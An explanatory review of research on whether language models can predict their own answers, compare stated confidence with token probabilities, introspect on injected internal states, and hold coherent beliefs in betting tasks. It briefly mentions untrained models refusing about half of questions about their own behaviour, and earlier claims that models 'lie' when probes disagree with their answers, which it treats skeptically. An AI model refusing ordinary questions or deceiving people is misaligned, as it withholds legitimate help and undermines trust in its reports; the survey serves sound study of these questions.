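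The training prompts included Wikipedia sentences to complete and sequences of countries or colours. The test prompts were of other kinds, such as sequences of animals, but the questions covered the same properties of the answers. A model had therefore been trained to predict the second character of its answers, but not on animal prompts.

Each training example contained only the model's most likely answer. For the prompt answered with "cat", "bear" or "bat", the example would contain only "a" as the second character, even though the second character is "e" in 30% of runs.

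To find out whether the models could nevertheless predict frequencies, Binder and colleagues calculated the binned MAD on 1,000 new prompts, with 20 answers and 20 predictions for each at temperature 1. They also included a cross-prediction condition, in which Llama and GPT-4o learned to predict each other. These are the results for Llama on the second character of the next animal in a sequence:

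| Condition | Binned MAD (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No training | 23.0 |
| Trained to predict itself | 8.7 |
| Cross-prediction | 21.3 |

Training reduced the error by more than 60%. Some of the remaining 8.7-point error may come from sorting pairs by observed frequency, which introduces bias. The self-trained models were also well calibrated for their second and third most common answers.

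This is surprising because a model that had learned its training task perfectly would always predict its most common answer. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally simulates the range of answers it might give and then computes the second character of each.

A simpler possible explanation is that the model has learned only to guess its most common answer. When its answers split 55/45, it is hard to tell which is more common, so the model may divide its predictions between them. When they split 95/5, the more common answer is easy to identify, and the model would usually predict it. Its predictions would then roughly follow the frequencies.

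The 8.7 comes from a property on which Llama did well. Llama also had a clear advantage in predicting itself for the first word of an answer, but not for whether the answer took a particular ethical stance or was among a given set of options. GPT-4o's advantage was more consistent across properties.

### How often the predictions were right

Binder and colleagues also measured how often a prediction matched the model's answer at temperature 0. The table gives the results after training, averaged over the new kinds of prompts.

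| Model whose answers are predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain both results. More training examples did not close the gap. In a separate test that varied the amount of training data, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points when predicting itself.

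GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 32.6% of the time before training and 49.4% after. Part of this rise may come from fewer refusals. Untrained models refused about half of the questions about their own behaviour, and Binder and colleagues counted refusals as wrong predictions. Refusals can't explain why models predict themselves better than each other, because trained models rarely refused.

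In another test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They did not train it on any questions about its new answers. On prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. The predictions had therefore at least partly followed the change.

Most models predicted properties of their longer outputs no more accurately than if they had always guessed the most common result. These properties were the sentiment of a film review, the name of a story's main character, and the length of a response. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model cannot simulate a long text internally before it gives a one-word prediction.

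Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer after the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own reaction correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. Always guessing the most common reaction would have been right 50% of the time.

### Why a baseline is needed

A model that nearly always gives the same answer is easy to predict. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tested 19 model configurations on rating-scale questions about healthcare decisions, repeating each case ten times. The most common rating for a case appeared in a median of 63% to 84% of runs, depending on the question. Someone who knew only that rating for each case could therefore predict most single runs correctly.

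A fair test compares the model's predictions with a baseline that uses no information about the particular prompt. Binder and colleagues used the most common answer for each type of question. For predicted rates, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, by Siqi Zeng, Andre Assis and Rowan Wang, uses the model's average rate over the test examples:

- score = 1 − (predicted rate − observed rate)²
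- skill = average score − average score when always predicting the mean rate

Suppose we ask two models how often they will answer "yes" to each of two prompts:

| | Observed rates | Predicted rates | Score | Baseline score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90%, 100% | 100%, 90% | 0.990 | 0.9975 | −0.0075 |
| Model B | 20%, 80% | 40%, 60% | 0.960 | 0.910 | +0.050 |

Model A has the higher score even though it predicts the wrong order for the two prompts. Its errors are small only because its behaviour hardly varies. Model B underestimates the difference between the prompts but predicts its direction correctly, and only Model B has positive skill.

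This baseline has a slight advantage, because its average is calculated from the same observed rates that the predictions have to match. A model would not have this average in advance, so a skill just below zero does not prove that its predictions are uninformative.

Skill on a rate question cannot exceed 0.25, because rates lie between 0 and 1 and always predicting their mean gives a score of at least 0.75. The maximum can be much lower for a model with consistent behaviour. Perfect predictions would have given Model A a skill of only 0.0025.

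### Predicting rates

Zeng, Assis and Wang published their benchmark in August 2026. It contains nine tasks based on questions about maths, coding, safety and social bias. Four tasks ask for a number between 0 and 1:

- *Feature rate*: how likely the output is to have some feature, such as more than 200 words or a safety warning.
- *Self-accuracy*: how likely the model is to answer a question correctly.
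- *Flip rate*: how likely a change to the prompt is to change the answer.
- *Confidence recall*: what confidence the model stated when it answered the question earlier.

Feature rate is the closest to predicting an answer distribution. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a Python function that finds the deepest level of nesting in groups of parentheses. The researchers asked how likely its code was to call any of a list of built-in functions. The model predicted 0.92, reasoning that programmers usually track a maximum with max(). In five sampled programs, it called max() once and used an "if" comparison in the other four.

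The observed rate is 1/5, or 0.20, so the error is 0.72 and the score is 1 − 0.72² ≈ 0.48. Answering 0.5 would have scored 0.91. Five samples are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, and it could easily be 50%, but they are enough to reject the prediction. If the true rate were 92%, only about one in 5,000 such experiments would produce fewer than two programs that call a listed function.

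Zeng and colleagues chose this case to illustrate a failure, so it isn't typical. Their appendix gives average scores for six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 100 examples each. The average is 0.767 for feature rate and 0.789 for self-accuracy. These are only slightly above 0.75, the lowest score a model could get on either task by answering 0.5 every time, since its error could never exceed 0.5.

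Rewording the questions made little difference. The average for feature rate stayed between 0.767 and 0.770 in all four versions. The average for self-accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.759 when the prompt no longer contained the correct answer.

The flip rate is the share of answer pairs that differ when every answer to the original prompt is compared with every answer to the changed prompt. If a model's answers split 70/30 on both prompts, the change has had no effect on the distribution, but 42% of pairs still differ on average. A model that interprets the question as "Will this change affect my answers?" could reasonably predict 0 and would be marked wrong by 42 percentage points.

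In another example, the change had a large effect that two of three models failed to predict. A maths problem states that Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so Alex weighs 498 pounds and their combined weight is 623. The researchers added a note that Alex's recorded weight "in this dataset" is 497 pounds. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine of ten runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten, and Claude Opus 4.7 in three. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked each model whether the note would change its answer. All three answered no and gave the reason that they would rely on the relationship stated in the problem. This prediction was right for Claude's most common answer but wrong for the other two models.

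### The best skill among 18 models

Zeng and colleagues averaged skill over all nine tasks for 18 models. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average, +0.147. More capable models did not consistently do better. For example, Qwen3 8B (+0.108) scored higher than the much larger Llama 3.3 70B (+0.056). Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.007, about the same as the baseline.

The average skill over the nine tasks can't exceed about 0.54, although Zeng and colleagues compare +0.147 with a maximum of +1 and note that it falls far short. The limit is 0.25 on each of the four rate tasks, 0.5 on the yes-or-no task and about 0.67 on each of the two tasks with three options. Only the two free-text tasks, for which the baseline score is set to zero, allow a skill of 1.

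The two free-text tasks also account for much of the measured skill. In one, the model predicts its full output, and in the other, it edits a prompt so that its answer changes. An average score of 0.66 on these two tasks would produce an overall skill of +0.147 even if the other seven averaged zero. The overall result is therefore weak evidence that any model can predict its own rates.

The ranking also uses only one sampled answer per prompt, with the temperature nominally set to 0, so the observed rate of a feature is always 0 or 1. Expected squared error is still lowest when the prediction equals the true rate, but the error on a single answer can't show how close the prediction is to that rate for a given prompt. If a feature appeared in half of a model's outputs on every prompt, perfect predictions of 0.5 would have zero skill.

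Changing the temperature or the number of samples had little effect on overall skill. However, the researchers ran this check on Llama 3.1 8B, which had almost no skill to begin with, so the result might be different for a model that predicts itself well.

### Training on many kinds of self-prediction

Zeng and colleagues then trained three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, with reinforcement learning, giving them a higher reward the closer their predictions were to their recorded behaviour. The training questions came from about 100 datasets that did not overlap with the test questions. Training on a mixture of tasks improved the overall skill of all three models and of the 4-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.

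Training on one task often improved performance on others, but not reliably. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate correct replies, did not transfer robustly to new tasks. Binder and colleagues had also used supervised fine-tuning, but they tested their models on the same properties the models had been trained on, so their results are compatible with a skill that does not extend far beyond the training questions.

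The two studies had different results on whether a model predicts itself better than another model does. After training on flip rates, Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. But Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B had an advantage when predicting themselves. Zeng and colleagues conclude that success depends at least as much on the predictor's general ability as on whether it is predicting itself.

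The type of question may explain part of the difference. Whether a misleading note changes an answer depends largely on how persuasive the note is, which any capable model can judge. Which animal a model names next depends more on that model's arbitrary habits. The "Are you sure?" test fits this pattern, since it also involved predicting whether added text would change an answer, and Llama had no advantage in predicting itself.

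### Summarizing possible free-text answers

For open questions, a model can describe its possible answers in a sentence instead of listing percentages. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) introduced SelfReflect, a measure for testing such summaries. If a model sometimes names Paris as the main city of France and sometimes Marseille or Toulouse, a good summary includes all three and shows which is most likely.

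SelfReflect tests whether a summary contains the same information as a set of sampled answers. The researchers sample 50 answers to a question, then sample further answers and hide one word at a time in them. A second model guesses the hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. If the summary is faithful, the two sets of probabilities for the hidden word should be nearly the same. The score is the average Wasserstein distance between them, so a lower score indicates a more faithful summary.

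The measure distinguished good summaries from ones with altered facts in 99.8% of cases, and from ones that only left out some possibilities or details in 94.2%. It agreed with the majority of human raters almost as well as individual raters agreed with each other (0.69 compared with 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Kirchhof and colleagues tested 16 models on 1,000 questions from each of three sets. They compared four kinds of summary: the model's single answer at temperature 0, a direct summary of all possible answers, a summary written after reasoning about the possibilities, and a summary written after reading a sample of the model's own answers. The table shows scores for four of the models, multiplied by 1,000.

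| Model | Questions always answered alike | Single answer | Direct summary | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 14B | 36% | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50% | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

None of these models wrote summaries that beat its own single answer when it hadn't seen samples. The single answer is again a strong baseline because, if a model always answers a question the same way, that answer is already the ideal summary. Of the four models, those that gave the same answer most consistently also lost the most by listing other possibilities.

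When the models failed, they consistently listed answers that they would almost never give. For Qwen2.5 72B, the summary written after reasoning mentioned several possible answers on 36% of questions even though the sampled answers all agreed. Models trained specifically to reason, such as QwQ 32B, had the same problem.

Part of the difficulty may be the prompt, because asking a model for all possible answers can easily lead it to list what might be true rather than what it would say if asked again.

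Summaries of samples did better for nearly every model. Qwen2.5 72B improved only from 91 to 84 (lower is better), but its summaries scored slightly better than human-written summaries of its samples on the same questions (88 versus about 90). The model can therefore describe its answer distribution well when given the answers, though this tests summarizing rather than predicting.

### Predicting the result of reasoning

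Many models reason before they answer, and the reasoning can change the result. A benchmark from March 2026, described in *Me, Myself, and π*, tests whether a model can predict where its reasoning will lead. It uses 196 ethical dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and collects three distributions for each dilemma:

1. The model reasons step by step and then states the probability that it would take each action. The researchers average ten such runs to get the target distribution.
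2. The model predicts, without reasoning, what probabilities it would state after reasoning.
3. The model states its probabilities directly, without reasoning or any mention of a future answer. The researchers call this its "gut" distribution.

They then measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the prediction and the gut distribution from the target. Suppose a model states 80/20 after reasoning (the target), predicts 70/30 and has a gut distribution of 50/50. The divergence from the target is 0.026 for the prediction and 0.193 for the gut distribution, so the model has correctly predicted most of the effect of its reasoning.

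For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the prediction had a much lower average divergence than the gut distribution. The researchers take this as definitive evidence that the model has access to its later conclusions before it reasons.

The comparison needs another baseline to support such a strong conclusion. Kullback–Leibler divergence heavily penalizes overconfident distributions, so a prediction may score better simply because it is less extreme. Suppose a model's gut distribution is 95/5 and it states 70/30 after reasoning. The gut distribution has a divergence of 0.32, while a 50/50 prediction has a divergence of only 0.08 despite containing no information about the dilemma. A model could therefore score well by becoming more cautious whenever it had to predict itself, without anticipating its reasoning. Comparing the predictions with a constant distribution, such as the model's average over other dilemmas,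 would test this explanation.

The benchmark also compared 11 models' predictions of themselves with their predictions of each other. Across its four tasks, which include predicting a particular word of the model's answer, models were better on average at predicting themselves (p = 0.021). The choice of dilemmas may have contributed to this result on the dilemma task, because the researchers generated 750 and kept only those on which three models strongly disagreed. If a model predicts that every model would answer as it does, it will often be wrong about the others on such dilemmas but right about itself.

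### Stated confidence and repeated answers

Often a researcher has only the model's stated confidence in a single answer. The natural comparison is how often the model gives the same answer when asked again. If it does so in nine of ten runs, the agreement is 90%. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) collects both measures for the same 1,000 questions in each language, along with token probabilities and verbal expressions of doubt.

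Questions about confidence are usually about whether the answer is correct, not whether the model would repeat it, so a mismatch between confidence and agreement does not necessarily mean that the model failed to predict its own answers.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest comparison so far, covering 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight tasks with fixed answer options, each model chose an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared this rating with the token probability of the chosen option, rescaled so that the options' probabilities summed to 1.

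Across individual questions, the average correlation between stated confidence and token probability was only 0.135, which means a linear relationship accounts for about 2% of the variation in token probabilities. The correlation rose to 0.48 when Zhang and colleagues first averaged the results within each combination of model, task and prompt. But knowing that one model is more confident than another on average does not help a user decide which of a model's individual answers are uncertain.

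They also compared instruction-tuned models with their base versions:

| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with token probabilities | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance from token probabilities | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The increases in distance and calibration error were statistically significant, but the difference in correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.054). Instruction tuning therefore made the confidence ratings less accurate as probabilities, though it may have made them slightly better at ranking questions.

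Comparing a model's stated confidence with its token probabilities requires both correlation and average error. If the token probabilities are 85% on half the questions and 95% on the others, a model that states 90% every time is off by only 5 percentage points, but its stated confidence doesn't distinguish the two groups. If it instead stated 55% and 65%, the correlation would be perfect, but every number would be 30 points too low.

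Zhang and colleagues found that a lack of variation explains much of the weak correlation. Smaller base models often gave ratings clustered around 8 or 10. Larger instruction-tuned models often had token probabilities close to 1, which left little variation for the ratings to match. Adding praise or criticism to the prompt could change how confident the ratings were but did not bring them closer to the token probabilities.

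On two question-answering tasks with free-text replies, the researchers instead sampled five replies per question, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated how spread out the replies were across the groups. Stated confidence usually tracked this spread better in instruction-tuned models than in base models. It also tracked the spread better on TriviaQA, which has factual questions with clear answers, than on CoQA, whose questions depend on an ongoing conversation.

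Other recent studies compare stated confidence and agreement between sampled answers as guides to whether an answer is correct. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the two were not interchangeable. Agreement gave the best Brier score and distinguished about twice as finely between answers, but took about ten times as much computation. Stated confidence also changed with the format in which the researchers asked for it.

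*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that agreement correlated slightly better with correctness than stated confidence did on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions (rank correlations of 0.31 and 0.21). With only 50 questions, the difference could easily be due to chance, and stated confidence did better on another measure. On 50 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the tested model, GPT-4.1 mini, gave readable confidence ratings for only three. Those ratings averaged 0.92, although the model got nearly all the problems wrong.

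## What a match or a mismatch shows about the model

Some researchers treat a match between a model's predictions and its answers as evidence that the model has access to its own internal states. Others treat a mismatch as evidence that the model does not believe the probabilities it gives. Each conclusion depends on an assumption that the comparison alone cannot test.

### Does a match show access to internal states?

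The first argument runs as follows:

1. The model's predictions about its own answers match the answers it gives.
2. Without access to its internal states, the model could not have predicted them so well.
3. Therefore, the model has access to its internal states.

A careful comparison can establish the first premise. The second premise is false if general knowledge, cues in the prompt or similarities between models would have produced equally good predictions.

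A model can predict its own answers to many questions from general knowledge. This knowledge includes the facts that Paris is the capital of France and that language models rarely get this wrong, so the model can predict that it will answer "Paris" almost every time. Any other capable model could make the same prediction. Binder and colleagues therefore define introspection as access to facts about oneself that one could not derive from training data alone.

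Ordinary training can produce accurate self-predictions that don't meet Binder and colleagues' definition. In *Me, Myself, and π*, researchers trained Qwen3 8B on 500 prompts to produce randomly assigned words as the first or second word of its reply. Afterwards, the model was better at answering questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", even though its training had not included them. General knowledge could not have helped, because the words were random. But the words were in the training data, so another model with the same data could presumably have learned to predict them too.

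Cues in the prompt can also be enough to produce a match. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models predict labels derived from their own hidden states, the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. In one task, the label reflected how strongly the model held to a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contained evidence for a false alternative, such as Rome. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only the words "France" and "Rome", in the form of the fixed numbers that represent them before the model does any processing. With three possible labels, Gemma 3 27B predicted its own label correctly 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the classifier.

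In another task, they used labels that still came from the hidden states but no longer corresponded to anything meaningful in the text. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B then fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

### Comparing a model with its near-twin

Llama and GPT-4o each predicted their own answers better than the other did, but the two models differ in their training data and much else. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model's predictions might fit its own behaviour best simply because no other model is as similar to it.

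A model can predict its own behaviour better than another model's without having special access to itself. Suppose model A's predictions have a correlation of 0.20 with its own behaviour, 0.10 with model B's, and 0.20 with that of a near-twin trained in the same way from different random starting values. The predictions then contain nothing specific to A.

Song and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Some of the OLMo models differed only in their random starting values. None had any training in self-prediction. The researchers measured each model's preference between two sentences in two ways:

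- *Direct*: the log probability the model assigns to the first sentence, minus the log probability it assigns to the second.
- *Prompted*: the same difference for the replies "1" and "2" to a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", averaged over both orders of the sentences.

The first experiment used 1,048 pairs of sentences, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and eight wordings of the question. All the models did better than chance on both measures, so they could interpret the questions. But the two measures often disagreed about individual pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only about 0.25.

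For the main analysis, Song and colleagues kept the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, since easy pairs can't be used to tell models apart. They then correlated each model's prompted preferences with every model's direct preferences, including its own. No correlation exceeded 0.25, even within a single model.

The correlations were higher for similar models, but a model did not predict itself significantly better than it predicted a near-twin, its own base or instruction-tuned counterpart, or another member of its family. Only unrelated models were significantly harder to predict, by 0.03. Song and colleagues then used a regression to control for the similarity between two models' direct preferences. A model with special access to its own probabilities should predict itself better than this similarity implies, but the models did slightly worse, by about 0.05 compared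 with unrelated models.

In the second experiment, the task was to choose which of two words better continued a text. It used 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random sequences of words. The nonsense and random sequences have no correct continuation, so on those items the two measures could not agree just because the model knew the right answer. The result was the same as in the first experiment, and in both experiments it held for the largest models alone.

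Song and colleagues accept that larger or closed models might do better. Their experiments are also limited because the questions were about English, not about the model. A model may correctly judge one sentence to be better English than another but give it a lower probability because its words are rarer. So the experiments are good evidence against using a model's grammar judgments to infer its probabilities, but weaker evidence about whether it could predict its own answers if asked directly.

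*Me, Myself, and π* asked untrained models about their own outputs and found a small average advantage for self-prediction. However, it compared each model with an average of the others, so a very similar model might have predicted its outputs equally well. A stronger test would be to ask an untrained model directly about its own answers and those of a very similar model.

### What kind of access?

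Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out four conditions for a model's report about its internal state to count as introspective:

- The report is accurate.
- It causally depends on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- This influence is internal, so the model is not just reading its own earlier output.
- The model internally represents the fact that it is in that state, and does not merely express the state in words.

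A match between predictions and answers satisfies only the first condition. For example, a model may accurately describe itself as a transformer (the standard design for language models) because its developers trained it to say so.

Lindsey argues that earlier studies have shown that models have some ability to predict their own behaviour, but that most did not examine the models' internal activity and so do not show how a model's claims about itself relate to its actual states. On this view, more comparisons between statements and outputs cannot settle the question, and a researcher has to change the internal state and see whether the report changes with it.

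Lindsey did this with "concept injection". In one example, he recorded a model's internal activity on a text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a control text. He then added the difference to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 reported one and related it to loudness or shouting. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and identified injected concepts in about 20% of trials. Lindsey stresses that the ability is unreliable and that he did not directly demonstrate the fourth condition.

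Singh and colleagues question even the link to internal states. In Lindsey's test, every injection also made the trial unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting anything odd. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B rarely reported an injection in normal trials but often reported one in the added ones. When given "the text was manipulated" as a third option, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

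This doesn't show that Claude would fail, because outsiders can't inject concepts into it. In a separate experiment, Lindsey found that Claude models could name an injected concept while correctly copying the text at the same position, so they have some ability to tell the concept from the text.

Even if a model predicts its own answers better than another model can, this doesn't show that it meets the fourth condition. Singh and colleagues note that Binder and colleagues' results are consistent with a model simulating its own answer, for example by internally arriving at "cat" and giving its second letter, "a". Another model would do worse because it would arrive at a different animal. The first model can do this without representing anything about its own states, just as you can find out which word you would say after "salt and" by silently finishing the phrase.

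In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) use a less demanding standard for introspection. They count a model that correctly infers its own temperature setting as a minimal example, but not a model that describes the process behind its creative writing. Lindsey's third condition would exclude the temperature case if the model infers the setting from how erratic its own text looks. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "introspection" means.

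### Does a mismatch show that the stated probabilities are not beliefs?

The second argument also has two premises:

1. The model states one distribution over a set of answers, but its own answers follow another.
2. If the model believed the stated distribution, its answers would follow it.
3. Therefore, the stated distribution is not what the model believes.

The second premise is often false. Suppose a forecaster is 70% sure it will rain tomorrow. If you ask her for a probability, she says 70%. If you ask "Will it rain, yes or no?", she says "yes" every time. Her stated distribution is 70/30 and her output distribution is 100/0, so the total variation distance is 0.3. Her answers are still consistent, because "yes" is the answer she considers more likely to be right.

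For a forecaster like this, the distance measures only her uncertainty. The distance would be 0.01 if she were 99% sure of rain and 0.49 if she were 51% sure, even though she would be equally consistent in both cases.

What consistency requires therefore depends on the request:

| Request to the forecaster | Consistent reply |
|---|---|
| "What is the probability of rain?" | 70% |
| "Will it rain? Answer yes or no." | "yes" every time |
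| "Draw tomorrow's weather at random, using your own probabilities." | "rain" in 70% of separate runs |
| "If I asked you many times whether it will rain, how often would you say yes?" | 100% |

When asked for an answer, a consistent forecaster gives the one she thinks best, which depends on how bad each mistake would be as well as on her probabilities. If missing a rainy day is *r* times as bad as a false alarm, she should warn of rain whenever its probability *p* satisfies *p* × *r* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/(*r* + 1). With *r* = 9, the threshold is 10%, so a forecaster who gives rain a 30% probability and still tells everyone to take an umbrella may be consistent.

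When a model is asked for a random draw, the frequencies of its answers should match the probabilities in the target distribution. A model that gives the same answer every time has failed to follow the instruction, but this doesn't show that its belief about the distribution is wrong. People are also bad at producing random sequences of coin flips, even when they know that a fair coin lands heads half the time.

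When a model is asked to predict its own answers, the prediction should match the distribution of its outputs for the original question. If the forecaster replies "70%" to the last question in the table, she is right about the weather but mispredicts her own answers. A mismatch directly shows an error in self-prediction only when the question asks for such a prediction.

Earlier research found a different mismatch. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, sometimes identified true statements better than the model's own answers did, and some researchers concluded that models "lie". *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) found that in many cases the probes were better calibrated on uncertain answers. In other cases, the probes did better on some questions and the answers did better on others. Here too, a disagreement between two measurements can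 have several causes, and deception is only one of them.

### The view that token probabilities reveal belief

A defender of the second argument can reply that actions show beliefs better than words do, and that a language model's most basic action is to assign probabilities to the next token. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) take this view in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* They call the token probabilities the model's "Revealed Belief" and its answer to a question about probability its "Stated Answer".

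The revealed belief is the probability a model gives each possible outcome as the next token of an unfinished text, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. One such text describes a fair die and ends with "The die lands on face". The stated answer is the model's reply to a multiple-choice question, such as "What is the probability that the die falls on face 2?" The study compared the two in more than 500 settings with dice, coins and choices between options, using open-weight models that were among the best in May 2024.

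These are some results for Llama 3 70B. The middle column shows the largest error in the revealed probability of any single outcome, and the last column shows the probability of choosing a wrong option in the multiple-choice question.

| Scenario | Largest error, revealed | Chance of a wrong stated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heads in two coin flips | 0.20 | 0% |
| Number of heads in three coin flips | 0.30 | 0% |
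| Four-sided die, after an unrelated roll of 1 | 0.21 | 1% |
| Four-sided die, result known to be above 2 | 0.24 | 0% |
| Four-sided die, result known to be even and above 2 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Total of two four-sided dice | 0.07 | 100% |

The model often stated the right probability when its token probabilities were far off, but the reverse happened in the last two scenarios. The two columns use different scales, so they can't show which method is more accurate overall, but they show that the methods can fail on different problems.

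Mondal and colleagues also found that the revealed beliefs usually favoured the first of several equally likely options, and that Llama 3 70B preferred "Left" to "Right" even when "Right" came first. Instruction tuning did not improve the revealed beliefs and often made them worse.

The approach works for base models, which don't reliably answer questions, and it gives a probability for every outcome instead of a single choice. But treating these probabilities as the model's beliefs about the die requires a further assumption. A language model learns to predict text, so its probability for "1" after "The die lands on face" is an estimate of what a writer would put next. Writers may mention some faces more often than others, even when the dice they write about are fair.

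In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) separate a model's certainty about the next token from the probability of the event the token describes. They gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten tasks, such as flipping a coin, rolling a die or picking a Shakespeare play. They ran each task five times as it was and five times with added wording, such as calling the die "fair" or asking for a choice "uniformly at random".

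Every answer was valid, but the token probabilities were far from the theoretical ones. Both models answered "heads" in all ten coin flips, with a token probability of about 0.998 or higher. Both also rolled a 4 all ten times. GPT-4.1 gave the 4 a probability of 0.96, or 0.92 when the prompt described the die as fair. Yet the models described the correct distributions when they explained the tasks in conversation.

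Not all of these gaps are errors. A model that always answers "Pick a Shakespeare play" with *Macbeth* has followed the prompt. The gap becomes an error when the prompt specifies a uniformly random choice. With that instruction, GPT-4.1's average probability for the play it picked fell from 0.66 to 0.20, still about eight times the correct value.

The probabilities that the interface returned may also differ from those used to draw the model's answers. The DeepSeek model rolled a 4 in all five runs of the plain die prompt, but its average recorded probability for that answer was only 0.3. If the answers were drawn from the recorded probabilities, all five would be 4 at most about once in 400 tries. This is a further reason to be cautious about reading the probabilities as beliefs.

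### What models bet on

If a model's token probabilities and stated probabilities disagree, a third kind of behaviour, such as betting, may show which is the better guide. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to bet up to $100 on events at given odds.

In one control test, they told each model that the market probability of heads for a fair coin was 75%. Someone who believes the true probability is 50% should bet on tails, and someone who believes it is 85% or more should bet on heads. When asked to flip a coin, GPT-4o answers "heads" at least 85% of the time. But when betting, it chose tails and staked exactly the right amount for a probability of 50%. Its bets therefore matched the probability it would state, not the frequency of its own answers.

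The main experiment found much less consistency. Pal and colleagues took 366 questions that opened on the forecasting site Metaculus after the models' training data ended. They measured each model's belief both from a written probability and from the token probabilities of "T" and "F" when the model had to say whether the event would happen. They then showed the model the market's odds and asked it to bet. No model bet on the side favoured by its measured belief in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side in most cases.

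The rain forecaster example shows how the true-or-false measure can produce such results by itself. Suppose a model assigns an event a 30% probability. It answers "F" every time when asked for "T" or "F", so its measured belief is close to zero. If the market's probability is 10%, the model should bet that the event will happen, but the researcher would count this as a bet against its belief.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the written probabilities also failed to predict the bets reliably. Revising the estimates towards the market's wouldn't explain the mismatch either, because a compromise still favours the same side. If a model's estimate is 60% and the market's is 45%, a revised estimate of 50% is still above the market's. GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models made perfect bets on coins, so an inability to work out the right bet is not a good explanation for their inconsistencies.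 The models may have formed new estimates when they reasoned about the bets, as the prompt told them to. Pal and colleagues accept that some of the inconsistencies may come from poor methods of measuring confidence.

Another of their tests shows that whether a model looks consistent can depend on how its confidence is measured. They told models that their answers were wrong and recorded how often the models kept those answers. A consistent model should keep an answer more often when it is more confident in it. For Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions, the rank correlation between confidence and keeping an answer was +0.64 when they measured confidence by repeated sampling. When they used token probabilities, it was −0.89, meaning that the model tended to keep answers less often when it was more confident in them.

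Pal and colleagues also tested whether models update probabilities correctly when given new evidence. If a patient has a 40% chance of diabetes, and a test result is three times as likely in people with diabetes, the chance should rise to 67%. They obtained the starting probability, the likelihoods and the final probability separately. The final probability typically differed from the one calculated from the first two by about 24 percentage points for Llama and by up to 50 for the other models. The starting and final probabilities again came from single-token replies of "T" or "F", so a model that always gives the likelier diagnosis would look incoherent even if its underlying estimates were sound.

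### Mismatches as miscalibration

Instead of asking what a model really believes, one can ask which distribution its outputs ought to match. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, propose this approach. They describe four kinds of miscalibration, each with its own target:

| Kind | What the researcher measures | What it should match |
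|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | sampled answers | the distribution that the prompt specifies |
| Semantic | confidence in a claim | how often such claims are correct |
| Distributional | the variety of answers | a reference distribution of valid answers |
| Metacognitive | the model's estimate of its own competence | its actual success |

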